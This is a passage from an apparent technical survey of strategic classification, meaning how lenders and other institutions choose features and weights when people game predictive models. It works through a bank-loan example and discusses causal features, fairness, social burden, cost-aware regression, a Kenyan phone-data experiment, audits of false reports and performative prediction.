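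Since true causes should keep a stable relation to the outcome, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes. They therefore think the study showed that the assumptions of causal prediction failed, and left open whether causal predictors do better when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt say something similar themselves. This should not reassure a bank much, because it would have to choose its causal features in much the same way, from published research and expert advice.

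To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues generated outcomes from

y = a · x + s · (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r contains several non-causal features, and s is 1 in the training data. The model with all the features predicted better than the model with x alone when s stayed at 1, but worse when s changed to −1.

A complete reversal (s = −1) is a severe test. If x and r are uncorrelated, the full model adds (1 − s)² times the variance of b · r to the error, and the causal-only model adds s² times the same variance. The full model is therefore worse only when s is below one half. At s = −1, it adds four times as much error as the causal-only model. In the equation, r also determines y directly, so the experiment compares a stable feature with unstable ones, whatever their causal roles.

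Neither side tested what happens when people deliberately game a model, which is a different problem from natural differences between environments. High blood pressure accompanies diabetes in every racial group, and nobody in these datasets changed a feature because one of the tested models rewarded it. Differences between regions or groups have no tendency to concentrate in the features a model relies on most, whereas people gaming a model target those features, especially the ones that are easiest to change. In terms of the single-feature example, the 16 tasks show what is lost by dropping the feature when v is close to zero, but not what is gained when v is large.

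### Learning from the first new borrowers

A bank could deploy a model, wait for the first loans to come due, and then decide whether to keep education as a feature by comparing the predictor that uses it with the one that doesn't. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how many new outcomes such a comparison needs in linear regression.

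In their setting, an analyst has many records from an old population and a few from a new one. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to a list of feature sets that may have kept their relation to the outcome. The analyst fits one predictor per set on the old records and uses the new ones mainly to choose among them. This can take far fewer new records than fitting a model from scratch, but only if the candidates differ enough. With n new records and k candidates, a careful procedure works when the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by something of the order of

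log(k) / n

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably exploit a much smaller difference, even with unlimited old data. Their positive result requires plenty of old data and a limit on how much the mix of features has changed.

In the single-feature example, when v is 16, using the regression weight gives an error of 1.5 and dropping the feature gives an error of 1. When v is 9, the errors are about 1.06 and 1. The difference is eight times smaller, so the bank needs roughly eight times as many new borrowers to choose correctly. Ordinary validation, which picks the candidate with the lowest error on the new records, may need 64 times as many. But a wrong choice also adds less error when the candidates are close.

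These results are consistent with the older claim that causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts. They also give a reason not to restrict a model to causes when the shift is small. For example, the causes of skin cancer keep their relation to the disease in a new group of patients, but one of the symptoms may too, and a model that includes this symptom could predict better.

In this analysis, the new population stays the same whichever predictor the analyst chooses, but a bank's applicants respond to its choice. If the bank drops education after seeing heavy gaming, applicants stop buying certificates. Education then becomes informative again, and the next comparison would favour bringing it back.

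### Equal treatment of similar applicants

Fairness, as well as accuracy, is a reason to drop features that people can game. Some people can get certificates much more easily than others, so a bank that rewards certificates also rewards that advantage.

The fairness condition of Harris and colleagues addresses this concern. It measures similarity by people's starting values on the causal features and their ability to improve them, and the difference between two people's predictions, ŷ and ŷ′, may not exceed the difference on that measure:

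|ŷ − ŷ′| ≤ ‖b<sub>C</sub> − b′<sub>C</sub>‖ + ‖(EE<sup>T</sup>)<sub>C</sub> − (E′E′<sup>T</sup>)<sub>C</sub>‖

The subscript C restricts the comparison to causal features. The vector b contains a person's starting feature values and E converts effort into changes in those features, so EE<sup>T</sup> describes how far the features move when the weights rise. Harris and colleagues prove that the causal coefficients satisfy this condition for any two people, provided outcomes are scaled so that the coefficient vector has length 1.

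Two applicants have the same income and education and can raise their incomes equally easily. One has an employer who pays for evening classes, so she adds 3w years of education when the bank gives education a weight of w. The other looks after his father in the evenings and adds none. If w is ½, she adds 1.5 years, which raises her predicted capacity 0.75 above his, although the two remain equally able to repay. In general, the gap between their predictions is 3w², so halving the weight reduces the gap to a quarter.

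Harris and colleagues construct a case where this gap grows without limit. Half of the n features are non-causal, and only one of two otherwise identical people can change them. If each non-causal feature has a weight of at least 1/√n, the two people's predictions differ by at least n/2. Much of this growth comes from assuming that the more fortunate person's ability to change each feature also increases with n. If that ability were fixed at one and the weights were exactly 1/√n, the gap would be ½ for any number of features.

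The gap between predictions for people who count as identical depends only on the weights of non-causal features, so any predictor that uses only causal features closes it, even if its coefficients are inexact. The bank needs the exact causal coefficients to keep differences in predictions proportionate for people who are similar but not identical. If the true slope on income is 1, for example, a slope of 1.5 exaggerates the effect of every difference in income by half.

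This definition of similarity ignores everything that affects repayment except the causal features. In the earlier table of six applicants, A and C both earn 4, but C has a supportive family and repays while A defaults. A rule that is fair in this sense must give them the same score if they can raise their incomes equally easily. C could reasonably complain that the bank ignored evidence in her favour, and A could answer that this evidence only reflects the family C was born into.

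### Who pays for a stricter rule

Even a rule that treats similar people alike may be expensive for them to satisfy. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense by what they call social burden, the average cost that people with a good true outcome would have to pay to be accepted:

social burden = E[ lowest cost of reaching f = 1 | y = 1 ]

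Milli and colleagues assume that responses leave true outcomes unchanged and that it takes more effort to reach feature values that indicate a better outcome. Any classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability of a good outcome. A decision maker who ignores strategic responses sets the threshold at 50%. Once people respond, lowering the threshold can't improve accuracy, so any gain has to come from raising it, which never makes acceptance easier for anyone. Milli and colleagues conclude that every gain in accuracy over the 50% threshold increases the social burden. The most accurate threshold has the highest burden of all those worth considering, and they recommend weighing accuracy against social burden and often choosing a threshold between 50% and the most accurate one.

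The burden can also fall unevenly. Under the bank's old cut-off of 5, an applicant with a predicted capacity of 5.5 did not have to spend anything. When the cut-off rose to 7.5, that applicant had to spend 1.6 on certificates. A similar applicant for whom certificates cost twice as much would have to spend 3.2, more than the loan is worth to them. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens in this way as the institution becomes more accurate, and they illustrate it with data on FICO credit scores.

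The theorem doesn't cover switching from one feature to another with a different cost, but the measure is still useful for comparing the rules in the six-applicant example. Applicants C, E and F would have repaid without changing anything. The table keeps the earlier costs and assumes a budget slightly above 3.

| Rule | Errors after the response, out of six | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| Income + education − 2 is at least 5 | 3 | 0 |
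| Education is at least 3 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Education is at least 7 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Income is at least 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Income is at least 6 | 0 | 2.00 |

The rule with no errors also places the greatest burden on good borrowers. But a high burden doesn't guarantee accuracy, since requiring seven years of education burdens them nearly as much and leaves three errors.

The income rules make A, B and D able to repay, a benefit that social burden leaves out. Góis and colleagues include it by giving applicants a long-term payoff. An approved applicant gains δ, pays for any changes, and loses a further δ₂ if they default, for instance by losing their home. The researchers ask whether applicants gain or lose on average when a bank stops assuming that people will not respond and starts to anticipate their responses.

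If defaulting costs applicants nothing, they lose. Under the assumptions of the proof, the new rule accepts only a part of the feature values that the old one accepted, so applicants must do more to be approved or give up. If δ₂ is large enough, they can gain. With C for the average increase in what people spend on changes, the condition for a gain is

δ₂ > [ C + δ · (G + B) ] / (I + B)

G is the share of people who repay and whom the bank used to approve but now rejects. B is the share who default and whom the bank used to approve but now rejects. I is the share who switch from gaming to improvement.

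Suppose the bank moves from the first rule in the table to the last. Everyone gets a loan under both rules, so G and B are zero. Applicants A, B and D, half of the total, switch from gaming to improvement. Total spending rises from 1.6 to 13.5, or by about 1.98 per person. Applicants therefore gain on average only if a default costs them more than about 3.97, which is more than the loan is worth to them. But Góis and colleagues give an example where applicants gain even when a default costs less than a loan is worth.

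The average also doesn't show who gains. A, B and D each spend between 1.1 and 2.6 more than before, but avoid a default. C, E and F lose however costly defaults are, because they would have repaid anyway and now spend 6 more in total for the same loans.

In simulations, Góis and colleagues also varied how much the bank prefers making a good loan to correctly refusing a bad one. If a bank with this preference ignores how applicants will respond, it approves more people and accepts more defaults. If it anticipates their responses, it can turn some of the people it would have refused into good borrowers. Applicants who lose a lot from defaulting benefit from this change, while those who care only about being approved may not.

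### Causes that people should not have to change

Dropping non-causal features steers people towards changing causes, but some of those changes are undesirable too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart disease. Diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects heart disease, so both are causes, but a doctor may prefer that a patient eat better before resorting to drugs with side effects. Whoever deploys the model must judge which changes are desirable, because a causal graph doesn't contain that information.

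A model with the true causal coefficients may encourage the wrong change. Suppose improving diet by one unit lowers a patient's risk by one point directly and also lowers cholesterol by half a unit, while each unit of cholesterol adds two points of risk. A unit of diet then lowers risk by two points in total, the same as a unit of medication. If a unit of diet costs the patient 3 and a unit of medication costs 2, the patient will choose medication. To make diet the better choice, the model has to assign it a direct effect of more than two points, over twice the real effect. Its predictions would then be wrong for anyone who changed their diet.

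Finding the rule that best encourages desirable effort is a hard optimisation problem in general, but Efthymiou and colleagues show that it becomes tractable when only one feature is desirable. They also study people who are unsure how the model works. These people favour changes that they expect to count for more and whose value they are more certain about, which may not be the desirable changes. Removing education from a bank's model will therefore not stop applicants from buying certificates until they believe that certificates no longer count.

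A regulator might also want different groups to have similar incentives to make desirable changes. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies how much performance the decision maker loses by meeting this requirement. An outside body decides which changes are desirable and how to measure the gap in effort between two groups. The decision maker then looks for the best rule that keeps this gap below a limit β.

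The requirement can reduce accuracy even when every feature is causal. Suppose income is the only feature, its causal coefficient is 1, and the bank gives it a weight of w. People raise their income by w divided by how difficult that is for them. If the difficulty is 2 for one group and 1 for the other, the first group raises its income by w/2 and the second by w. The gap is w/2, so a limit of 0.25 forces the bank to reduce the weight from 1 to 0.5. The bank then underestimates the effect of every difference in income.

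The researchers computed the best permitted rules for a census dataset on incomes, with occupation, type of employer and education as the desirable features, and grouped people by age, country or education. The limit on the gap reduced accuracy most when the groups differed in education, because such groups differ in the same features that the rule was supposed to reward. Accuracy also recovered most slowly in that case as the limit was relaxed. When the groups differed in age or country, a strict limit substantially reduced accuracy only if making changes was also harder for some groups than for others, and accuracy recovered quickly as the limit was relaxed.

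Efthymiou and colleagues also derived upper bounds on these losses, so that a lender could estimate the loss from a limit before adopting it. On credit-default data from Taiwan, the bounds that depended on which rules the limit allowed came close to the actual loss of accuracy as the researchers relaxed the limit. The more general bounds barely changed and were far above the actual loss. For both datasets, the researchers simulated the responses and measured accuracy against an assumed linear relation between features and true quality. A lender's real losses would also depend on hidden causes such as family background, which this measure leaves out.

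## Keeping manipulable features at a reduced weight

A bank that can predict how applicants will respond to its model can keep education and give it less weight instead of dropping it. In the earlier example with a single feature, this always gave a lower error than dropping education if the bank knew how much gaming to expect. The methods for choosing the weights differ mainly in what the bank has to know in advance.

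### Why the best weight is lower than the fitted one

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the simplest case, in which a decision maker uses one piece of data to estimate one hidden trait. In the loan example, the trait is an applicant's background, and without gaming, years of education beyond two would equal background exactly. If the bank gives education a weight of w, each applicant adds w · m years' worth of certificates, where m is their gaming ability. Suppose that background and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. As long as the bank keeps its predictions right on average, its squared error is

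error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

If the bank then regresses background on education among applicants who have responded to w, it finds a slope of

fitted slope = 1 / (1 + w²)

| Weight on education | Fitted slope after the response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (lowest error) | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (weight equals fitted slope) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (fitted to past borrowers) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

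Using the weight fitted to past borrowers is as bad as ignoring education. A bank that keeps refitting might arrive at a weight of 0.68, where refitting to the data produced under that weight gives the same weight again, but a weight of 0.59 gives a lower error.

The reason is that the error has two sources. Gaming weakens the link between education and background, and the bank may also use the wrong slope for the information that remains. At 0.68 the slope is the best one for that information, so the whole error of 0.32 comes from the weaker link. Lowering the weight slightly reduces gaming, which strengthens the link roughly in proportion to the change. The error from using the wrong slope grows with the square of the change, so it is negligible at first. At 0.59, the weaker link accounts for 0.26 of the error and the wrong slope for 0.03.

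Keeping the weight at 0.59 requires commitment, because at each review the bank's analysts will find that 0.74 fits the latest data better. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 if applicants kept behaving as before, but the error would rise to 0.37 once they responded to the new weight.

A small lender may have no reason to reduce the weight. If applicants buy certificates to impress lenders in general, a lender that does so alone barely reduces gaming and predicts worse than its competitors. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the equivalent of 0.68. They suggest that government intervention could improve on this outcome, and that collusion between lenders might too.

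When background and gaming ability are unrelated, the two weights differ modestly, and the best weight is at least 79% of the one that matches its own data, however much people game. Commitment can help the bank far more when people with supportive backgrounds game least. Gaming then narrows the differences in education, and the bank may need a weight above 1 to magnify those that remain.

The advice to use a lower weight can also be wrong. A university might value the ability to prepare for a test because it helps with later courses, in which case the university learns more about something it cares about when applicants game more. An employer might want to encourage the effort itself. Frankel and Kartik show that either aim, if strong enough, can make the best weight higher than the one that matches the data it generates.

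### Refitting until the model stops changing

Refitting after every response has the advantage that the bank doesn't need to know anything about gaming. In the example above, a bank that starts with a weight of 1 and refits to the latest applicants each time gets weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, which approach 0.68.

This process can also fail to settle. Suppose gaming ability varies three times as much, with a standard deviation of 3. When the weight is high, applicants game so much that education looks almost useless as a predictor, so the bank gives it little weight. Applicants then stop buying certificates, education looks informative again, and the bank restores the high weight. The weight ends up alternating between 0.87, with an error of 5.24, and 0.13, with an error of 0.76. A constant weight of one third would give an error of 0.56.

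Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change, and convexity is the loss's minimum upward curvature. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the number on the left, so convergence is fast when the data change little in response to the model.

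A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Harris and colleagues point out that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk. In a variant of the earlier coin example, the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θx, where x is 1 or −1, and the true chance is ½ + 0.6θx. If θ starts at 0.5, repeated refitting moves it to 0.3, then 0.18, and on towards 0. The theorem guarantees this convergence because the number in its condition is 0.6. At θ = 0, the coin is fair and the squared error is 0.25, the highest for any θ. At θ = 0.5, the coin lands as predicted 80% of the time and the error is 0.20.

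### Estimating the cost of manipulation

A bank can avoid this trial and error if it knows how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, build this knowledge into the training objective. They assume that the cost of a change grows with its square, so a person who faces weights w moves from their natural features x to

x′ = x + g · C<sup>−1</sup>w

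The matrix C holds the cost of changing each feature, and its off-diagonal entries record whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. The number g is the person's gaming ability. The bank then chooses the weights that minimise the average of

[ y − w<sub>0</sub> − w · (x + g · C<sup>−1</sup>w) ]²

Ordinary regression is the special case in which nobody can change their features. As a feature gets easier to change, the objective shifts weight from it to features that are harder to change. The objective also penalises a feature if changing it makes other useful features easier to change.

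Björkegren and colleagues argue that choosing features by theory assumes that the chosen ones are impossible to manipulate and that the others take no effort to manipulate. This criticism applies better to features chosen for being hard to fake than to causal features. A predictor that uses only causal features can tolerate an easy change to income because repayment changes too. Björkegren and colleagues' model leaves out such cases, since it assumes that changing a feature never changes the outcome. A bank could use the model to decide how much weight to give education, but the model would treat a real rise in income as gaming.

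To estimate the costs, they pay randomly chosen people to change one behaviour at a time and measure the response. If a payment of one cent per text message leads people to send ten more texts, the cost parameter for texts is 0.1. A bank could similarly offer some customers a small payment for each certificate. These customers would learn that the bank is interested in certificates, but not how much weight its model gives them.

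The researchers first tested the method in a simulation they designed to show how ordinary approaches can fail. The most predictive of three features was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on the original data and nearly 4,000 after people changed their features in response. The regression that accounted for how hard each feature was to change had an error of 9.2 on the original data and 1.9 after people responded.

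Repeated refitting on all the data collected so far eventually came close to the same result. Its error was 626 after the first refit, 4.4 after the third and 2.1 after the hundredth. When the researchers refitted on only the latest data, the weights alternated between high and low, as in the example with a standard deviation of 3.

They also tested inaccurate cost estimates. When the estimates were twice the true values and ignored the links between features, the error was 10.8. This is far better than ordinary regression, but slightly worse than giving everyone the average prediction, which would have an error of about 10. Refitting twice from this starting point reduced the error to 2.5, so even a poor estimate of costs can help a bank avoid the worst early rounds.

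### The field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change the behaviours that raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what a model inferred about them. The models predicted income, intelligence (measured by a standard puzzle test), and an index of overall phone activity.

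In some weeks, the participants used their phones without incentives. In others, the app offered to pay them for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to a limit of 250. Texts proved much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th. The estimates of how manipulating one behaviour affected the difficulty of manipulating another were so noisy that the researchers set them all to zero.

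In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned participants either an ordinary rule or one that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change. They also varied whether participants saw the rule, and gave those who did a calculator that showed how each behaviour would affect their payment. The table shows the two rules for income.

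| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Ordinary rule (cents per action) | Cost-aware rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The model predicts that people will change each behaviour by its weight divided by the cost of changing it. Under the ordinary rule, a person with a gaming ability of 1 would make about one more call a week and send about 11 fewer texts. The cost-aware rule cuts the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on outgoing texts by 73%, so the same person would send only about three fewer texts. People who saw the rules in the experiment tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, but the estimates were too noisy to confirm the predicted amounts.

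The next table shows the typical prediction error for all three outcomes together, in dollars of weekly payment. The average payment was about $3.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Incentives, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Incentives, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The cost-aware rule had 13% lower error when people could see how it worked. For income alone, the advantage was 5%, based on 165 weekly observations. About a third of the overall advantage remained when the rule was hidden, perhaps because smaller weights make a model more reliable even without gaming.

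In the experiment, showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by an estimated 23%. A decision maker who switched from a hidden ordinary rule to a published cost-aware one would see error rise by only 8%. Björkegren and colleagues had used the estimated costs to predict a rise of at most 4% before they showed anyone the rules.

These results are strong evidence that people respond to published rules and that anticipating the response helps. They are weaker evidence on how much useful information a bank can preserve by keeping manipulable features. The simple rules for income and intelligence explained less than 2% of the variation even before anyone gamed them, so a flat payment would have been almost as accurate. Phone activity was much easier to predict, but that index summarises the same kind of data as the features. The experiment also had no rule that left out the most easily manipulated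 features, so it didn't compare keeping them with dropping them.

### An algorithm for both kinds of feature

Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed a training algorithm for models that use both causal and non-causal features. It needs to know which features are causal and how much each change costs, and it works in rounds:

1. Use data from before any response to estimate an outcome function, which predicts the outcome from the causal and non-causal features.
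2. For each candidate classifier, work out how people would respond. Predict each mover's new outcome from their *new* causal features and *original* non-causal ones.
3. Choose the classifier that best matches these predicted outcomes, and deploy it.
4. Collect the new features and outcomes, use them to improve the outcome function, and repeat.

The original non-causal features substitute for the hidden causes. In the earlier table of six applicants, A earns 4 and has one year of education, which shows that her family is unsupportive. If the bank's rule leads her to earn 5 and buy two years' worth of certificates, the algorithm combines her new income with her original education and correctly predicts that she will default. An ordinary model would use all three years of education and predict that she will repay.

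After deployment, the bank no longer sees A's original education. The algorithm therefore estimates it using a density model, which describes how common each combination of features was before anyone responded. It averages all the starting points from which a person could have reached their present features, giving more weight to the more common ones. If A, B and C all earn 4 and now have three years of education, but started with one, two and three, the algorithm assigns each of them two years, which is right on average but loses the differences between them.

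New data help most if people move to combinations of features that the bank has rarely seen. Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that favours classifiers that draw people into such regions. They reduce its strength over time, so that training favours exploration at first and accuracy later.

In one simulation, people with good outcomes formed two groups at opposite corners of a square, and people with bad outcomes formed two groups at the other corners. No straight line can separate the good outcomes from the bad, so ordinary training reached 50% accuracy. The algorithm learned nothing useful from its deployments without the regulariser. When the regulariser was added, it learned that one of the bad-outcome groups could move to a region where outcomes are good, chose a classifier that gave that group a reason to move, and reached 100% accuracy.

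The researchers also compared training methods on the card-fraud and spam datasets over ten rounds of deployment. They simulated the responses and the new outcomes.

| Training method | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training, refitted each round | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Anticipates responses but assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
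| Full algorithm without the regulariser | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Full algorithm with the regulariser | 87.8% | 92.7% |

Anticipating responses accounted for at least half of the improvement over ordinary training. Predicting how outcomes would change added about eight percentage points on each dataset, and the regulariser added about one point or less. A causal-only model refitted every round also improved over time, but much less than the full algorithm. In this direct comparison, keeping non-causal features worked better than dropping them. The conditions favoured that result, because the researchers had generated the non-causal features from the hidden causes and gave the algorithm accurate information about how hard each change was to make.

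Some of this accuracy came from making the people being scored worse off. On the card-fraud data, the researchers measured welfare as the average benefit from predictions minus the cost of responding, on a scale from −1 to 1. Welfare was 0.25 under ordinary training and −0.65 under the full algorithm, even though the algorithm moved nearly 14% of people from a bad outcome to a good one. The objective doesn't penalise the effort people make in response to the classifier. A lender that used the regulariser would also be asking some applicants to make costly changes with uncertain results, partly so that it could learn from them.

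### Using causal coefficients to find a better rule

Harris and colleagues take a different approach, in which the bank adjusts its weights in small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the performative risk, which shows how the squared error changes as each weight rises. If everyone converts effort into features equally well, the gradient is

2 · ( E[(ŷ − y) x] + E[ŷ − y] · EE<sup>T</sup>(θ − θ*) )

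Here ŷ is the prediction, y the true outcome and θ the current weights, while EE<sup>T</sup> describes how far the features move when the weights rise. The first term is the gradient that ordinary training would use, and the second accounts for how people respond to the weights. When a higher weight leads people to raise a feature by one unit, the prediction rises by θ and the outcome by the causal coefficient θ*, so the error changes by the difference. The bank therefore needs θ* even if it doesn't intend to use it as its rule.

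In the earlier example, income has a causal coefficient of 1 and a regression slope of 1.5. Suppose the bank measures income relative to its original average, everyone responds equally, and the bank never corrects its average prediction. At a slope of 1.5, the gradient is 3, of which the second term contributes 0.75. Gradient descent takes the bank to a slope of about 1.19, which has a lower error than either 1 or 1.5.

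The correction barely matters here, because the first term alone would take the bank to 1.20. It mattered much more in a one-feature case that Harris and colleagues simulated, where ordinary gradient steps went in the wrong direction and steps along the full gradient reached the best rule. Even the full gradient may lead only to a local minimum, since the risk can have several.

This formula is of limited use to a bank because it assumes that all applicants respond equally. If they do, re-centring the predictions is enough, as in the earlier comparison of the two slopes, because it makes the average error zero and removes the second term. If they respond unequally, the formula doesn't apply, and the bank would also need to know how its errors are related to each applicant's ability to respond, which it cannot observe directly.

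### What each method has to know

All of these methods replace the question of which features are causal with other questions, or add to it.

| Method | What the bank must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight with commitment (Frankel and Kartik) | How much gaming ability varies and how it relates to the hidden trait | The weight is too high or too low, or the bank gives in to refitting |
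| Repeated refitting | Nothing about costs or causes, but it needs outcomes after every round | The weights may alternate, or settle on a poor model |
| Cost-aware regression (Björkegren and colleagues) | The cost of changing each feature and how it differs between people | Underestimated gaming makes the rule too much like ordinary regression, and real improvement counts as gaming |
| Training on predicted outcomes (Horowitz and Rosenfeld) | Costs and which features are causal | Wrong costs misplace people, and wrong labels reduce accuracy gradually |
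| Full risk gradient (Harris and colleagues) | Causal coefficients and a common response | Errors in either can send the weights in the wrong direction |
| Causal-only predictor | Which features are causal | Wrong labels discard useful features or keep ones that people can game |

Manipulation costs are probably easier to learn than causal effects, because a bank can measure a change in education within weeks but may wait years to see who repays. Cost estimates can also come from people's predictions instead of experiments. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behaviour. The costs implied by their answers were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates. Such predictions would help a bank judge which features are easiest to game, but not how far to reduce their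 weights.

A bank that underestimates what gaming costs applicants will be too cautious, and at worst it loses the feature's predictive information. Overestimating the cost is more dangerous. If certificates cost half as much as the bank expected, applicants buy twice as many, and the variance from gaming is four times what the bank planned for. In the earlier single-feature example, dropping education was better only when the variance exceeded four times the planned value, so a bank in that position could overestimate costs by a factor of two and still be right to keep the feature.

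The cost of manipulating a feature can fall by much more than half when someone starts selling the manipulation, as companies did with access to strangers' credit accounts. Experiments run before such a service exists will overestimate the cost of manipulation once it does. Björkegren and colleagues tried to allow for this by holding focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and by discussing with every participant ways to change their phone use before measuring any costs.

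## Distortions that causal features do not remove

A bank that scores applicants on income alone no longer has to worry about certificates, but its predictions can still go wrong for reasons unrelated to its choice of features. For example, applicants may lie about their income, or the bank's own interest rates may cause defaults. Both problems can arise even without the difficulties covered earlier, which were hidden causes that correlate with income or that applicants can change.

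### False reports

True income affects both repayment and the income an applicant reports, but reported income does not itself affect repayment. Reported income is therefore a non-causal feature, even though true income is a cause of repayment.

In the original table of six applicants, four repaid after A, B and C really raised their incomes to 5. If those three falsely claim to earn 5, only three of the six repay. Raising the required income to 6 removed every error when the increases were real, but if all six applicants can falsely claim to earn 6, the bank lends to all of them and half default.

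Lenders usually respond by checking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a lender that chooses its audits together with its scoring rule. For each feature, the lender sets a probability p of detecting a false value. Let Δ be the difference between an applicant's payoff when accepted and when caught. The expected cost of a lie is then

cost of faking + p · Δ

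Applicants lie if this is less than both the least effort needed to qualify honestly and the value of being accepted. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant is one point short, acceptance is worth 1 and Δ is 2.

| Way to gain the point | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
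| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

She overstates her assets when the detection rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. Detecting 20% of false asset reports and 15% of false income reports would be just enough to stop her from lying.

However, audits do not stop people from gaming the score honestly. If the credential has no effect on repayment, like education in the loan example, people who would have lied take a useless course instead. A bank could score only income, but the cheapest honest option would then cost 0.8 instead of 0.6. This would make lying more tempting, so the bank would have to detect 25% of false income reports instead of 15%.

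Too much auditing can make decisions less accurate, because audits sometimes flag honest applicants. Suppose that 60% of applicants are good borrowers and the rest can qualify only by lying, which lowers their payoff by 0.2. With acceptance still worth 1 and Δ still 2, lying stops being worthwhile once the bank detects 40% of lies. If the bank wrongly flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches liars, about 74% of its decisions are correct just below that detection rate and 98% at 40%. At a detection rate of 80%, only 95% are correct, because the bank flags more honest applicants and lying has already stopped.

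A bank can deter the same lies with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm checks more often and sets milder penalties. They also show that some lying may remain under the best policy, since deterring the people with the least to lose can cost more than it is worth.

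### Estimating how many reports are false

A bank can estimate how common false reports are without checking every applicant. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use the fact that a real job helps someone repay and an invented one does not. If having a job has the same effect on everyone, their formula for a yes-or-no feature reduces to

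share of false reports = (true effect − apparent effect) / true effect

Suppose that before the bank deployed its model, 80% of people with a job repaid and 40% of people without one did, and that having a job caused the whole difference. After deployment, 72% of those who report a job repay, and still 40% of those who don't. The gap has shrunk by 20%, from 40 points to 32, so 20% of the reported jobs are false. Applicants who found real jobs in the meantime do not distort this estimate, because their jobs raise their repayment rate by the full 40 points.

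Zapzalka and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants who lied about their employment. The estimates stayed accurate regardless of how many applicants had really found work, but became noisy when employment had little effect on the outcome.

They also applied it to Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Data on patients insured directly by the government came without an incentive to exaggerate, and mortality served as the later outcome. The estimated share of false reports was significantly above zero for two diagnoses that affect payments, and not significantly different from zero for two that don't. The true shares are unknown, but one would expect this pattern if insurers exaggerate only when it raises their payments.

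The method assumes that no hidden cause affects both the feature and the outcome. In the earlier group of six whose backgrounds affected their incomes, the repayment rate at an income of 5 fell from 100% to two thirds after the lower earners raised their incomes. All of those increases were real, but if a few other applicants still earned 4 and defaulted, the formula would imply that a third of the reported incomes were false.

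### Predictions that change the outcome

The relation between verified income and repayment can also become unstable if the bank uses its predictions to set interest rates. Income then affects repayment both directly and through the interest rate. The second effect depends on the bank's model, so the overall relation does too.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases where a person's outcome depends on the prediction made for that person but not on predictions made for others. The term does not cover car navigation, because a driver's travel time also depends on the routes recommended to other drivers.

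Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out what this does to a model fitted to old data. Suppose the chance of default is

default = 0.35 − 0.05 × income + ½ × predicted default

and the bank's old model predicts 0.7 − 0.1 × income. For people with an income of 5, it predicts 20%, and 20% default. If a new model predicts 40% for the same people, 30% will default. A causal-only predictor fitted to the old records would still expect 20%, although nobody has lied or changed their income.

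If the outcome rises by α for each unit of the prediction, the average squared error of a predictor fitted under the old model rises by

α² · E[ (f<sub>new</sub>(x) − f<sub>old</sub>(x))² ]

where f<sub>old</sub> and f<sub>new</sub> are the two deployed models. In the example, this is ¼ × 0.2² = 0.01, which corresponds to the error of 10 percentage points.

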